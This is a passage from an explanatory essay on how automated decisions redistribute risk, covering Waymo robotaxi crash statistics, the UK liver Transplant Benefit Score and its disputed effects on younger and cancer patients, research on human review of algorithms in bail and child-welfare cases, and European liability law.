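Crashes did not rise in any category, and those that injured pedestrians and cyclists fell by at least as much as injury crashes overall. On these figures, Waymo meets the European expert group's demand that no category of road user face more harm, which the invented city's policy did not meet. This is the best evidence so far that letting a machine make decisions can reduce total risk without making vulnerable groups worse off.

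Some crash counts are still too small to show whether pedestrians gain more than cyclists or motorcyclists. Cyclists had nine crashes where 65 were expected. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from about 74% to 94%. The categories are also broad. A fault that endangered only children getting off school buses might not show up in the pedestrian figures, because those children are a tiny part of the category.

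### Who gains most

Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, 389 were junction crashes and about 177 were crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. In absolute numbers, most of the benefit therefore comes from fewer collisions between vehicles.

The airbag figures give a rough idea of how that benefit is divided. Airbags deployed in Waymo's own cars 95% less often than in human-driven ones, but crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were only 82% less frequent. Subtracting the first group of crashes from the second leaves those in which airbags deployed only in another vehicle. Waymo had about 66 of these, 56% fewer than the roughly 149 expected with human drivers. People in other vehicles are safer around a Waymo than around a human driver, but the drop in crashes severe enough to set off an airbag is larger for people inside the Waymo.

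This doesn't prove that Waymo's planner favours its passengers. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, and in such a crash the front airbags are more likely to deploy in the car behind. Inattentive drivers running into the back of robotaxis would produce the same gap, and no planner can make them pay attention. But a robotaxi that brakes sharply for no good reason can also contribute to such a crash. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, and the totals don't separate crashes in which its car was hit from those in which it hit someone else.

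Part of the drop in injuries to vehicle occupants may also come from robotaxis carrying fewer people, since they have no driver and often travel empty. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell just as much, so empty seats can't explain most of the improvement.

### How good is the human benchmark?

Waymo chose the comparison, did the calculations and profits from a good result. But the crash counts come from reports that American law requires, peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The main difficulty is deciding what human drivers would have done.

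Waymo adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. That estimate is national and may be wrong for Phoenix or San Francisco. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, notes that a car with an average crash rate falls somewhere between a drunk driver and a sober one. He used a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans as they drove, in which a "model" driver, who was sober, rested, attentive and cautious, crashed 33% less often than drivers overall. Most of the difference came from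 attention, and sobriety alone made almost no difference to the overall crash rate. If the same 33% applied to injury crashes, then excluding bad driving and dropping the correction for unreported crashes would lower the human rate to about 1.71, and Waymo's rate would still be 61% below that. This is only a rough check, because the 33% includes many minor crashes, but it suggests that Waymo would also pass the stricter UN and EU comparison with a careful driver.

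Newer cars protect people better whoever is driving, a "risk subsidy" that Koopman and Widen warn about. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap.

Other limits are harder to measure. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. It also excludes crashes that a Waymo car may have helped cause without touching anyone, because police records omit such vehicles too. It adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous.

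Crash rates per mile also don't show whether the total number of crashes falls, since robotaxis may add traffic. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk puts another car on the road and may add risk from the first mile. Waymo's argument that it would have to increase all driving by over 80% to cause more crashes overall therefore can't be right in general. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, so injury crashes involving cars would rise if fewer than 18 of every 100 robotaxi miles replaced miles that people would otherwise have driven. Taxi rides probably replace car trips more often than that, but very cheap rides could bring the share below 18%.

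### The insurers' check

The most useful outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and kept only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own later figures.

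The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% fall in San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes over a longer period, whereas the IIHS figure includes crashes that damaged only vehicles. Robotaxis seem to reduce injury crashes much more than crashes that damage only vehicles.

The IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so IIHS researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for its competitors. Because the good results apply only to Waymo, and its willingness to publish may be a sign that it expected to look good, they can't show that automated driving in general is safer.

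### What a falling crash rate leaves hidden

Suppose Waymo could have chosen a setting that left cyclists more room and led to five cyclist crashes instead of nine, but 100 front-to-rear crashes instead of 88. Either setting would look far safer than human driving for both types of crash. The published figures would show that cyclists' risk had fallen by 86%, but not that it could have fallen by 92%. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers shows whether they are an improvement, but measuring how their planner trades one person's safety against another's requires comparing different settings of the planner.

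Harm to cyclists can fall sharply even if the planner gives them no weight. In the Munich simulations, the selfish version ignored everybody outside the car, yet harm to vulnerable road users was 56% lower than with the basic planner. In Li and Okhrin's tests, the selfish car created 75% less risk for others than the standard one. A car that avoids collisions to protect itself will also hit fewer other people. If a company used such a planner on the road, a regulator could see deaths fall in every group and wrongly conclude that the car was treating everyone fairly.

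Watching the cars wouldn't settle the question either. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical versions usually chose almost the same path, and the difference became clear only when he added up the results of many scenes. A passenger or police officer would have little chance of noticing a few centimetres of bias, but the company could find it by testing its planner in simulation with different weights. If a regulator made the company publish the results, cyclists could argue about the setting as well as the crash rate.

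## How a liver allocation algorithm redistributed risk in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom ranks liver patients under a written policy, whereas robotaxi companies don't publish how their planners weigh one person's safety against another's. Since a policy change on 20 March 2018, a statistical formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has determined which adults get the first offer of many donated livers. Fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years, and a larger share of livers went to older patients and a smaller share to younger ones.

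Previously, each liver went to a transplant centre based on the donor's location, and the centre offered it to one of its own patients in great need. Doctors measured need with UKELD, a score calculated from a few blood tests. The new National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) ranks patients at all seven UK centres together, using a longer formula than UKELD.

### Need, utility or benefit

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, set up a working group in November 2013 to compare ways of offering livers. The group had to find the one that would result in the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined it. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that such a scheme can pursue need, utility or benefit, and that each aim would lead to a different choice among, say, three patients competing for one liver.

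| | Expected years of life in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Patient B | 3.5 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Patient C | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

A rule based on need gives the liver to A, who will probably die first without it. A rule based on utility gives it to B, who is expected to live longest after the transplant. A rule based on benefit gives it to C, whose life the transplant is expected to extend the most.

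Allocating livers by need is easy to understand, most national schemes do it, and doctors can predict who is most likely to die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live long after receiving one. Allocating by utility gains the most years of life from each liver, but it leaves the sickest waiting and relies on predicting survival after a transplant, which doctors find difficult. Allocating by benefit is a compromise that requires both predictions, and the charity calls it the hardest aim to check.

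In November 2014 the working group recommended ranking patients by benefit. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how statisticians compared the options. They fitted one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated how livers would have been allocated among a separate set of patients whose data they had not used to fit either model. They tried ranking patients by predicted survival on the list, by predicted survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two, which is the benefit. For each ranking they counted deaths on the list and years of life, and ranking by benefit did best. But both counts are totals, which can hide a transfer of risk between groups of patients.

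### Counting days within five years

When a liver becomes available from a donor whose brain has died, a computer uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient to calculate a score for most of the adults on the list:

score = M2 − M1

M2 is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next five years with this liver, and M1 is the number without a transplant. The computer adds up the patient's chance of being alive on each of the about 1,826 days in that period, so a day that she has a 90% chance of reaching counts as 0.9. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score also depends on the donor's characteristics, so the order of patients can change from one liver to the next.

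In 2024 researchers modelled the score using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, all of whom were ill enough to join the list. They compared two age groups.

| Median, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Predicted survival without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
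| Median score | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the difference between two medians is not the median of the differences. Of the 624-day gap between the groups in the third row, 598 days come from predicted survival without a transplant and 26 from predicted survival with one.

The older patients were no sicker by the usual measures. Both groups had a median UKELD of 56, and they also had similar scores on the measures that doctors use in the United States and much of Europe. Yet the algorithm gave three-quarters of the older patients a score of 1,116 or more, and three-quarters of the younger patients a score of 1,095 or less. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

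The score counts only the first five years, so any decades a young patient would live after that don't raise her score. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 4 years without a transplant and 30 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The liver would give the younger patient 26 more years and the older patient 11. Within the first five years, however, the younger patient gains only one year and the older patient gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

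Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose the five-year limit for convenience, because they had only five years of follow-up data readily available. The same researchers wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, and they see the algorithm as another system that predicts something other than what its makers care about. They add that the limit defeats much of the purpose of measuring benefit. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so M2 is roughly four and a half years for most groups, and the score mostly measures need.

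A defender could accept this and still support the ranking. The 65-year-old will die within a year without this liver, whereas the 30-year-old has four years in which another may come, and her score will rise as she gets sicker. This argument is serious, but it depends on M1 accurately predicting how much longer younger patients can wait. Records of survival without a transplant stop when a patient gets one, and under the old rule doctors tried to transplant the sickest first. Nobody knows how long those patients would otherwise have lived, so the model has to estimate it from people who stayed on the list. The Edinburgh researchers warned that limited follow-up and biases in waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate.

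If older patients die three times as fast as younger patients with the same UKELD, the score is protecting people to whom the old formula gave too little priority. But if much of that gap is an artefact of the data, the score has been sending livers to the wrong patients.

### Fewer deaths at first

Allen and colleagues report that mortality on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after a transplant did not get worse. Death rates also became more equal across age groups as more livers went to older patients. Judged on deaths alone, the scheme seems to have reduced an existing inequality, which is a better argument for it than the overall fall in deaths.

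Later results were less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, shows how many adults died on the waiting list or left it because they had become too ill.

| | Joined before the scheme | Joined since |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

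Each range covers people who joined in different years. The best years since 2018 were clearly better than any earlier year, but the worst was no improvement. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

The bad years may have little to do with the score. In the year before the reform, surgeons performed 1,017 liver transplants from deceased donors. Over the next seven and a half years, which included the pandemic, they averaged about 883 a year. A ranking can't prevent deaths caused by a shortage of livers. The score may not fully explain the good years either, because the country moved from regional to national sharing on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped very sick patients in regions that previously had too few livers. Separating the two effects would have required a period of national sharing under the old formula.

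The score also determines who receives the liver in only a minority of transplants. It doesn't cover livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, which a centre's own doctors still allocate. Of the 6,623 transplants since the reform, 2,389, or a little over a third, went to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer who accepted an offer made to them by name. The share is slightly higher if one allows for a few months in 2020 when the scheme stopped making such offers.

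Doctors have used the livers they control to soften the score's effects. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that damages the bile ducts and is typically diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. Its statement, *NLOS*, calls the livers that doctors control a lifeline for some of the charity's members. Doctors' discretion therefore protected some patients whom the algorithm had disadvantaged, though a patient's chances would again depend on which centre treated her.

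### How cancer appeared to lengthen life

Some patients with liver cancer lost out for a different reason. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, criticised the score. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the score implausibly predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For about three years, it rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer.

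The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to separate groups of people. The cancer group may have been younger or healthier in ways the models didn't record. A pneumonia model had a similar fault. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment kept more of them alive.

Defenders of the algorithm replied in *The Lancet*. A reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of their letters. In one, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers, that their cancer may return after an early transplant, and that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. In the other, they warned that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. The critics answered in July 2023 in *UK liver transplantation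 allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues).

The first defence could explain why cancer patients as a group gain less from an early transplant, but it doesn't justify a model that predicts a better outlook for a patient when a tumour is added to her record and nothing else changes. The agency re-estimated the score in October 2022, before the dispute was published. Patient groups were still asking in April 2025 whether the change had worked.

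### What people could foresee, read and change

The objection from predictability applies differently to these two harms. Anyone who understood the five-year limit could have foreseen its effect on young patients, and in 2015 a patient group told the developers through official channels that the limit would understate what young adults stood to gain. By 2019 a paper for the liver advisory group at NHS Blood and Transplant had warned that the scheme "may disadvantage selected cohorts of patients", but the agency failed to act on the prediction. The cancer fault was much harder to foresee, because it became visible only when someone ran comparable patients through both sets of models.

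That is a warning to anyone who expects a simple model to reveal its own mistakes. The score is a regression of a standard kind, in which the chance of surviving to day t is

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

S₀(t) is the survival curve for a baseline patient, each x is a fact about the patient, such as a blood result, and each b is the weight estimated for that fact from the data. Anyone with the list of weights can read the formula. But no weight represented cancer, because the model used a different list of weights for patients with cancer, so reading the weights didn't reveal the fault.

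Readable weights were more useful when the agency wanted to change the models. The non-cancer models took into account whether the patient was in hospital, which was statistically significant in the data. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, the agency set the weight for this factor to zero. If the weight had been 0.4, being in hospital would have multiplied a patient's estimated risk of death by exp(0.4), or about 1.5. With a weight of zero, it has no effect on the estimate. This factor is questionable because whether a patient is in hospital depends partly on how cautious her doctors are and how far away she lives. But statisticians estimate all the weights together, so removing one can leave the others slightly wrong.

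A committee couldn't make the same correction to a neural network, because no single number in the network sets the effect of being in hospital. Engineers would have to remove that information from the data and retrain the network, which might change many other patients' scores in ways nobody intended. Two equally accurate networks can also give the same patient different scores by chance. British patients don't face this problem, because fitting a regression twice to the same data gives the same result.

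The five-year limit, however, would cause the same problem in a more powerful model with the same target. Such a model might predict those five years better, but it would still leave out later years. The test that exposed the cancer fault would also still work, because it requires only the system's answers.

On 11 September 2019 the agency introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases, and an untested change to the liver scheme went live with them. The change altered how many patients appeared by name when the computer matched a liver to the list. The agency removed it eight days later. Like Waymo's school-bus update, the change reached everyone at once. Fitting the score more carefully would not have caught the problem, which had nothing to do with how complex the model was.

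People can also add rules around a score without changing it. The British Liver Trust (2024) welcomed a new priority for people with long-term liver disease whose organs suddenly begin to fail. Many are young adults, and 70% used to die within 28 days. For patients with rarer conditions who still need a transplant, the scheme sets aside about one liver in ten at random and considers how long they have waited. A hospital can explain this openly chosen share to a patient in a sentence.

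### No appeal against the ranking

The liver score creates little of the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described, because a public agency adopted the rule and its statisticians publish the results. The agency also admits the mistake of September 2019 in its ninety-month review. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* provide for published minutes. But a patient could still struggle to find out why she had not been offered a liver.

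In 2018 PSC Support told patients on the list to expect a letter about the new scheme. Five years later the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She worked out how her age affected it from an online calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the score's critics, had built with his team. Her case shows that patients need to be able to change their age or a blood result and see what happens to their score, without having to follow the mathematics.

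A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that this was an overstatement, since some younger patients did score high enough once they were very sick. Without a public calculator, neither patients nor most doctors could easily check the claim.

Meredith couldn't have challenged her score even if she had known it. Doctors can take a case to a national panel if a patient falls outside the criteria for joining the list, but they couldn't override or appeal against the ranking. Surgeons could decline an offer, and they turn down many because the liver doesn't suit the patient. One patient received 34 offers. But surgeons couldn't take a liver offered to the person at the top and give it to someone lower down whose score they thought was wrong.

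The ranking also depends on data from hospitals. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* requires transplant centres to send regular, accurate updates so that the computer can rank patients properly. If a centre is late, a patient who has become sicker may keep an outdated score that is too low, through no fault of the model or the agency.

The scheme has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a taxi company does, because it answers to ministers and doesn't profit from the trade-off. But the liver advisory group's terms of reference give votes to the transplant centres and a representative for children's transplants, and none to patients. Laura Barton, a programme manager at the agency, reports in Derek Manas's *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the agency has since recruited patients to its advisory groups and made their attendance a condition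 of a valid meeting.

A healthy person who does not yet know whether they will need a liver could accept an age preference as a fair bet over a whole life, since most people can expect to be both young and old. This defence of the preference offers little to a person who needs a liver at 30 and may not reach 60 without one.

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked the agency to have the calculation peer-reviewed and explain it openly, reconsider how it treats age, and take account of how patients live while they wait. One patient, aged 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and for much of that time could do little but sleep on the sofa. The score counts each day of waiting as a full day of life, however ill the patient is, so being expected to survive a long wait lowers a patient's priority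 for a liver.

### What the review decided

The agency's formal review began with a survey of patients and families, which British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) publicised that March. In September the reviewers presented draft recommendations at two public webinars. PSC Support set out the main ones in its response to the draft:

- A new score should rank patients by need, using quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD.
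- It should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients with cancer and rarer conditions should join the same system as everyone else, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
- Patients should have an appeals process, and a calculator should let people work out priority scores.
- The agency should be able to change the scheme quickly when new evidence appears.

The last of these responds to the draft's report that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. The agency could set one weight to zero within months of a discussion, but other agreed changes were delayed for years. This only partly supports the claim, often made by supporters of algorithms, that a rule in software is easier to correct than people's habits. PSC Support wants proper funding and computer systems for the replacement.

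The reviewers thus chose need over benefit, although the change is smaller than it sounds if the present score already measures mostly need. Removing age would alter the ranking most. In the Edinburgh data, a list based on UKELD alone would rank the two age groups equally. Younger patients would then get more livers and older patients fewer, which would shift risk back to older patients. If M1 is right about how quickly older patients die, more of them would die waiting. Before it decides, the agency can estimate the size of this shift by simulating the new score on past patients and publishing deaths and waiting times for each age group, which the original comparison of totals didn't do.

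Quality of life will be harder to include. According to the draft, doctors lack validated tools for measuring it in these patients. Someone will also have to decide how much relief from constant itching or exhaustion should count against another patient's risk of dying, because no model can learn that from survival records.

By December 2025 the review was complete, and Manas announced that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 critique, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way the scheme matches livers to patients.

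## Whether human review and liability law keep someone answerable

British surgeons can refuse a liver offered to their patient under the Transplant Benefit Score, but they can't give it to someone lower on the list. Many policies on automated decisions go further and require that a person be able to overrule the computer. Supporters of human review hope it will catch mistakes and keep someone responsible for each decision. After harm occurs, liability law requires someone to pay for it or defend what happened.

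### Why people stop checking

A reviewer can correct a system only if she is paying attention when it fails. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues call people's tendency to become complacent when supervising a reliable machine the "control problem". They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare faults for more than about half an hour. The system may also work too fast, or use too much data, for anyone to check. People may come to trust it over their own senses, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Experts are as prone to complacency as novices, and training doesn't remove it.

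Zerilli and his colleagues conclude that, with some exceptions, nobody should use an automated system for a safety-critical decision unless it is significantly better at that decision than people are. Supervisors stay alert when a system is poor, and they are hardly needed when it is nearly perfect. The danger arises when a system is right often enough that its supervisor becomes less alert, but still makes errors that she needs to catch.

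This rule is sensible for safety, but it weakens human review as a source of accountability. A supervisor will rarely be able to improve on the decisions of a system that meets the condition, even though her name will still be on them.

For example, suppose a reviewer notices 60% of a system's errors but also overrules 5% of its correct decisions. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
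|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors she corrects | 60 | 6 |
| Errors she adds | 45 | about 50 |
| Errors after review | 85 | about 54 |

Human review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × s, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and s is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes. A reviewer with the same c and s can therefore reduce errors in a less accurate system but add them in a more accurate one.

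A better division of labour can avoid some of this. Zerilli and his colleagues praise a system designed for New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year. The computer can accept a claim but never reject one, and staff decide the rest, so they spend their time on hard cases instead of watching the computer settle easy ones. This wouldn't work for allocating livers, because giving a liver to one patient means denying it to another.

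### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well they did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

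| People with AI, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation with a good system would often have got better results from the AI alone. In one set of experiments, participants had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. They were right about which hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

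This is awkward for policies that require human review, because organisations tend to adopt a system where it outperforms their staff. When matching photographs of faces, for instance, people helped by AI never did better than the AI alone in the earlier studies discussed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*.

The experiments may understate what practised reviewers can do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most gave participants little chance to learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. There was tentative evidence that results were better where participants got this feedback, and explanations seemed to help only alongside it. A hospital could tell its reviewers how the cases they overruled turned out, but a court can't tell a judge what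 a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Human reviewers also help more when their mistakes differ from the machine's. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups combining doctors and AI did better than doctors or AI alone for this reason, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. A reviewer who sees the computer's answer first may copy its mistake. Asking her to record her own judgement beforehand can help, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

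### Judges who overruled a score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. Between 2016 and 2020, the judges decided 37,855 cases with a computer's risk scores and recommendation in front of them. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one.

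A judge who overrules the algorithm may be more lenient than its designers rather than mistaken. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. As in the New York study, cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could use the records of judges who released nearly everybody with similar scores to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

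At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by tossing a coin when they overruled the algorithm. About 90% did worse than the algorithm in those cases, while the other 10% did better.

Better and worse judges overruled the score about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

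A court would benefit from letting only the better judges overrule the score, but it would struggle to identify them. They had similar experience to their colleagues, though fewer had worked in law enforcement, and the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to rely on. The result also depends on which score is used, since judges generally did better than the score used in the randomised bail trial described earlier.

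### A score that helped social workers

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found a more encouraging result in a Colorado county, where small teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being taken into foster care within two years. For 17 months, the teams could see the scores only for randomly chosen families. The researchers followed the 4,681 children in the trial through hospital records.

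Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, though this result alone is borderline (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams achieved this without investigating more families.

The teams also did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history but left out the new allegation, which only the team had heard. The teams' notes suggest that having this summary let them think more about what had recently changed at home. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

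The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had done so. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it would have done no better than the teams that had the score, unless investigations prevented an implausible amount of harm. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together do better than either alone. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because the difference in harm between the teams and the algorithm's best case wasn't statistically reliable. The trial gives much stronger evidence that social workers did better with the score than without it.

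### When review only adds someone to blame

A human reviewer who has no extra information, or no time to use it, is mainly there to take the blame. The Colorado teams had information the computer lacked and several minutes to discuss it. Waymo's remote assistant was confirming one fact about a street in Austin, more than a thousand miles away, and wrongly told the car that it wasn't facing a school bus with active signals.

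Green thinks most review requirements create reviewers of this kind. He examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee approve every result. Fourteen stress that staff may use their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies ask.

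Green's more serious criticism is that requiring human review makes bad tools acceptable. If officials don't trust an algorithm to decide alone, he argues, they should improve it or stop using it, but a promise of human review lets them adopt it anyway. When Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, it relied on their discretion to correct the tool's faults. It also upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentence.

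Human review can also shift blame onto junior staff, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective could have checked more carefully, but his superiors had chosen to give him a system that the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

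An agency can blame a judge for a mistaken decision, but the judge can also blame the algorithm's score. The economist Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed advice.

Closer public scrutiny of the reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a re-election vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

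Green would hold the institution answerable instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval. His account of the evidence now looks somewhat too pessimistic, since reviewers in the Colorado trial used a score well. But few agencies produce evidence of that kind, which his proposal would require.

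### Who answers under the new laws

Lawmakers have started to decide who is responsible when a computer makes the choice. The main European laws give different answers.

| Law | Who answers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system, while an insurer pays the victim | Passed, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
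| German Road Traffic Act | The vehicle's keeper, whatever the cause of the fault | Rules for driverless vehicles in force since July 2021 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, including the maker of the software | Covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, duty of human oversight | The system's provider and the organisation using it | Originally due from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone it to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products |

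Under the British Act, a company must take responsibility for how an approved car drives. While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat with careless driving. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its approval, and the company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information. An injured cyclist can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier 2018 Act without proving that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the company.

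German law makes the keeper of a vehicle pay for injuries it causes even if the keeper did nothing wrong, up to €10 million per accident when the vehicle was driving itself. A driverless vehicle must also have a human "technical supervisor", who can remotely switch it off or approve an unusual manoeuvre but needn't watch it constantly. The law also adopts the German ethics commission's ban on choosing between victims by personal characteristics, and requires the car to put human life above property. Neither the law nor the commission settles how much room a car should give a cyclist.

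The EU directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove her case, the court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused her injury, provided she shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence.

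The AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises. Companies must design high-risk systems so that a person can understand, overrule and stop them, and organisations that use these systems must assign competent staff to oversee them. The Act does at least explicitly mention the risk of over-reliance. It covers software that triages emergency patients but leaves most requirements for cars to separate rules on vehicle approval. It gives injured people no right to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

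### Dividing the blame for a Tesla crash

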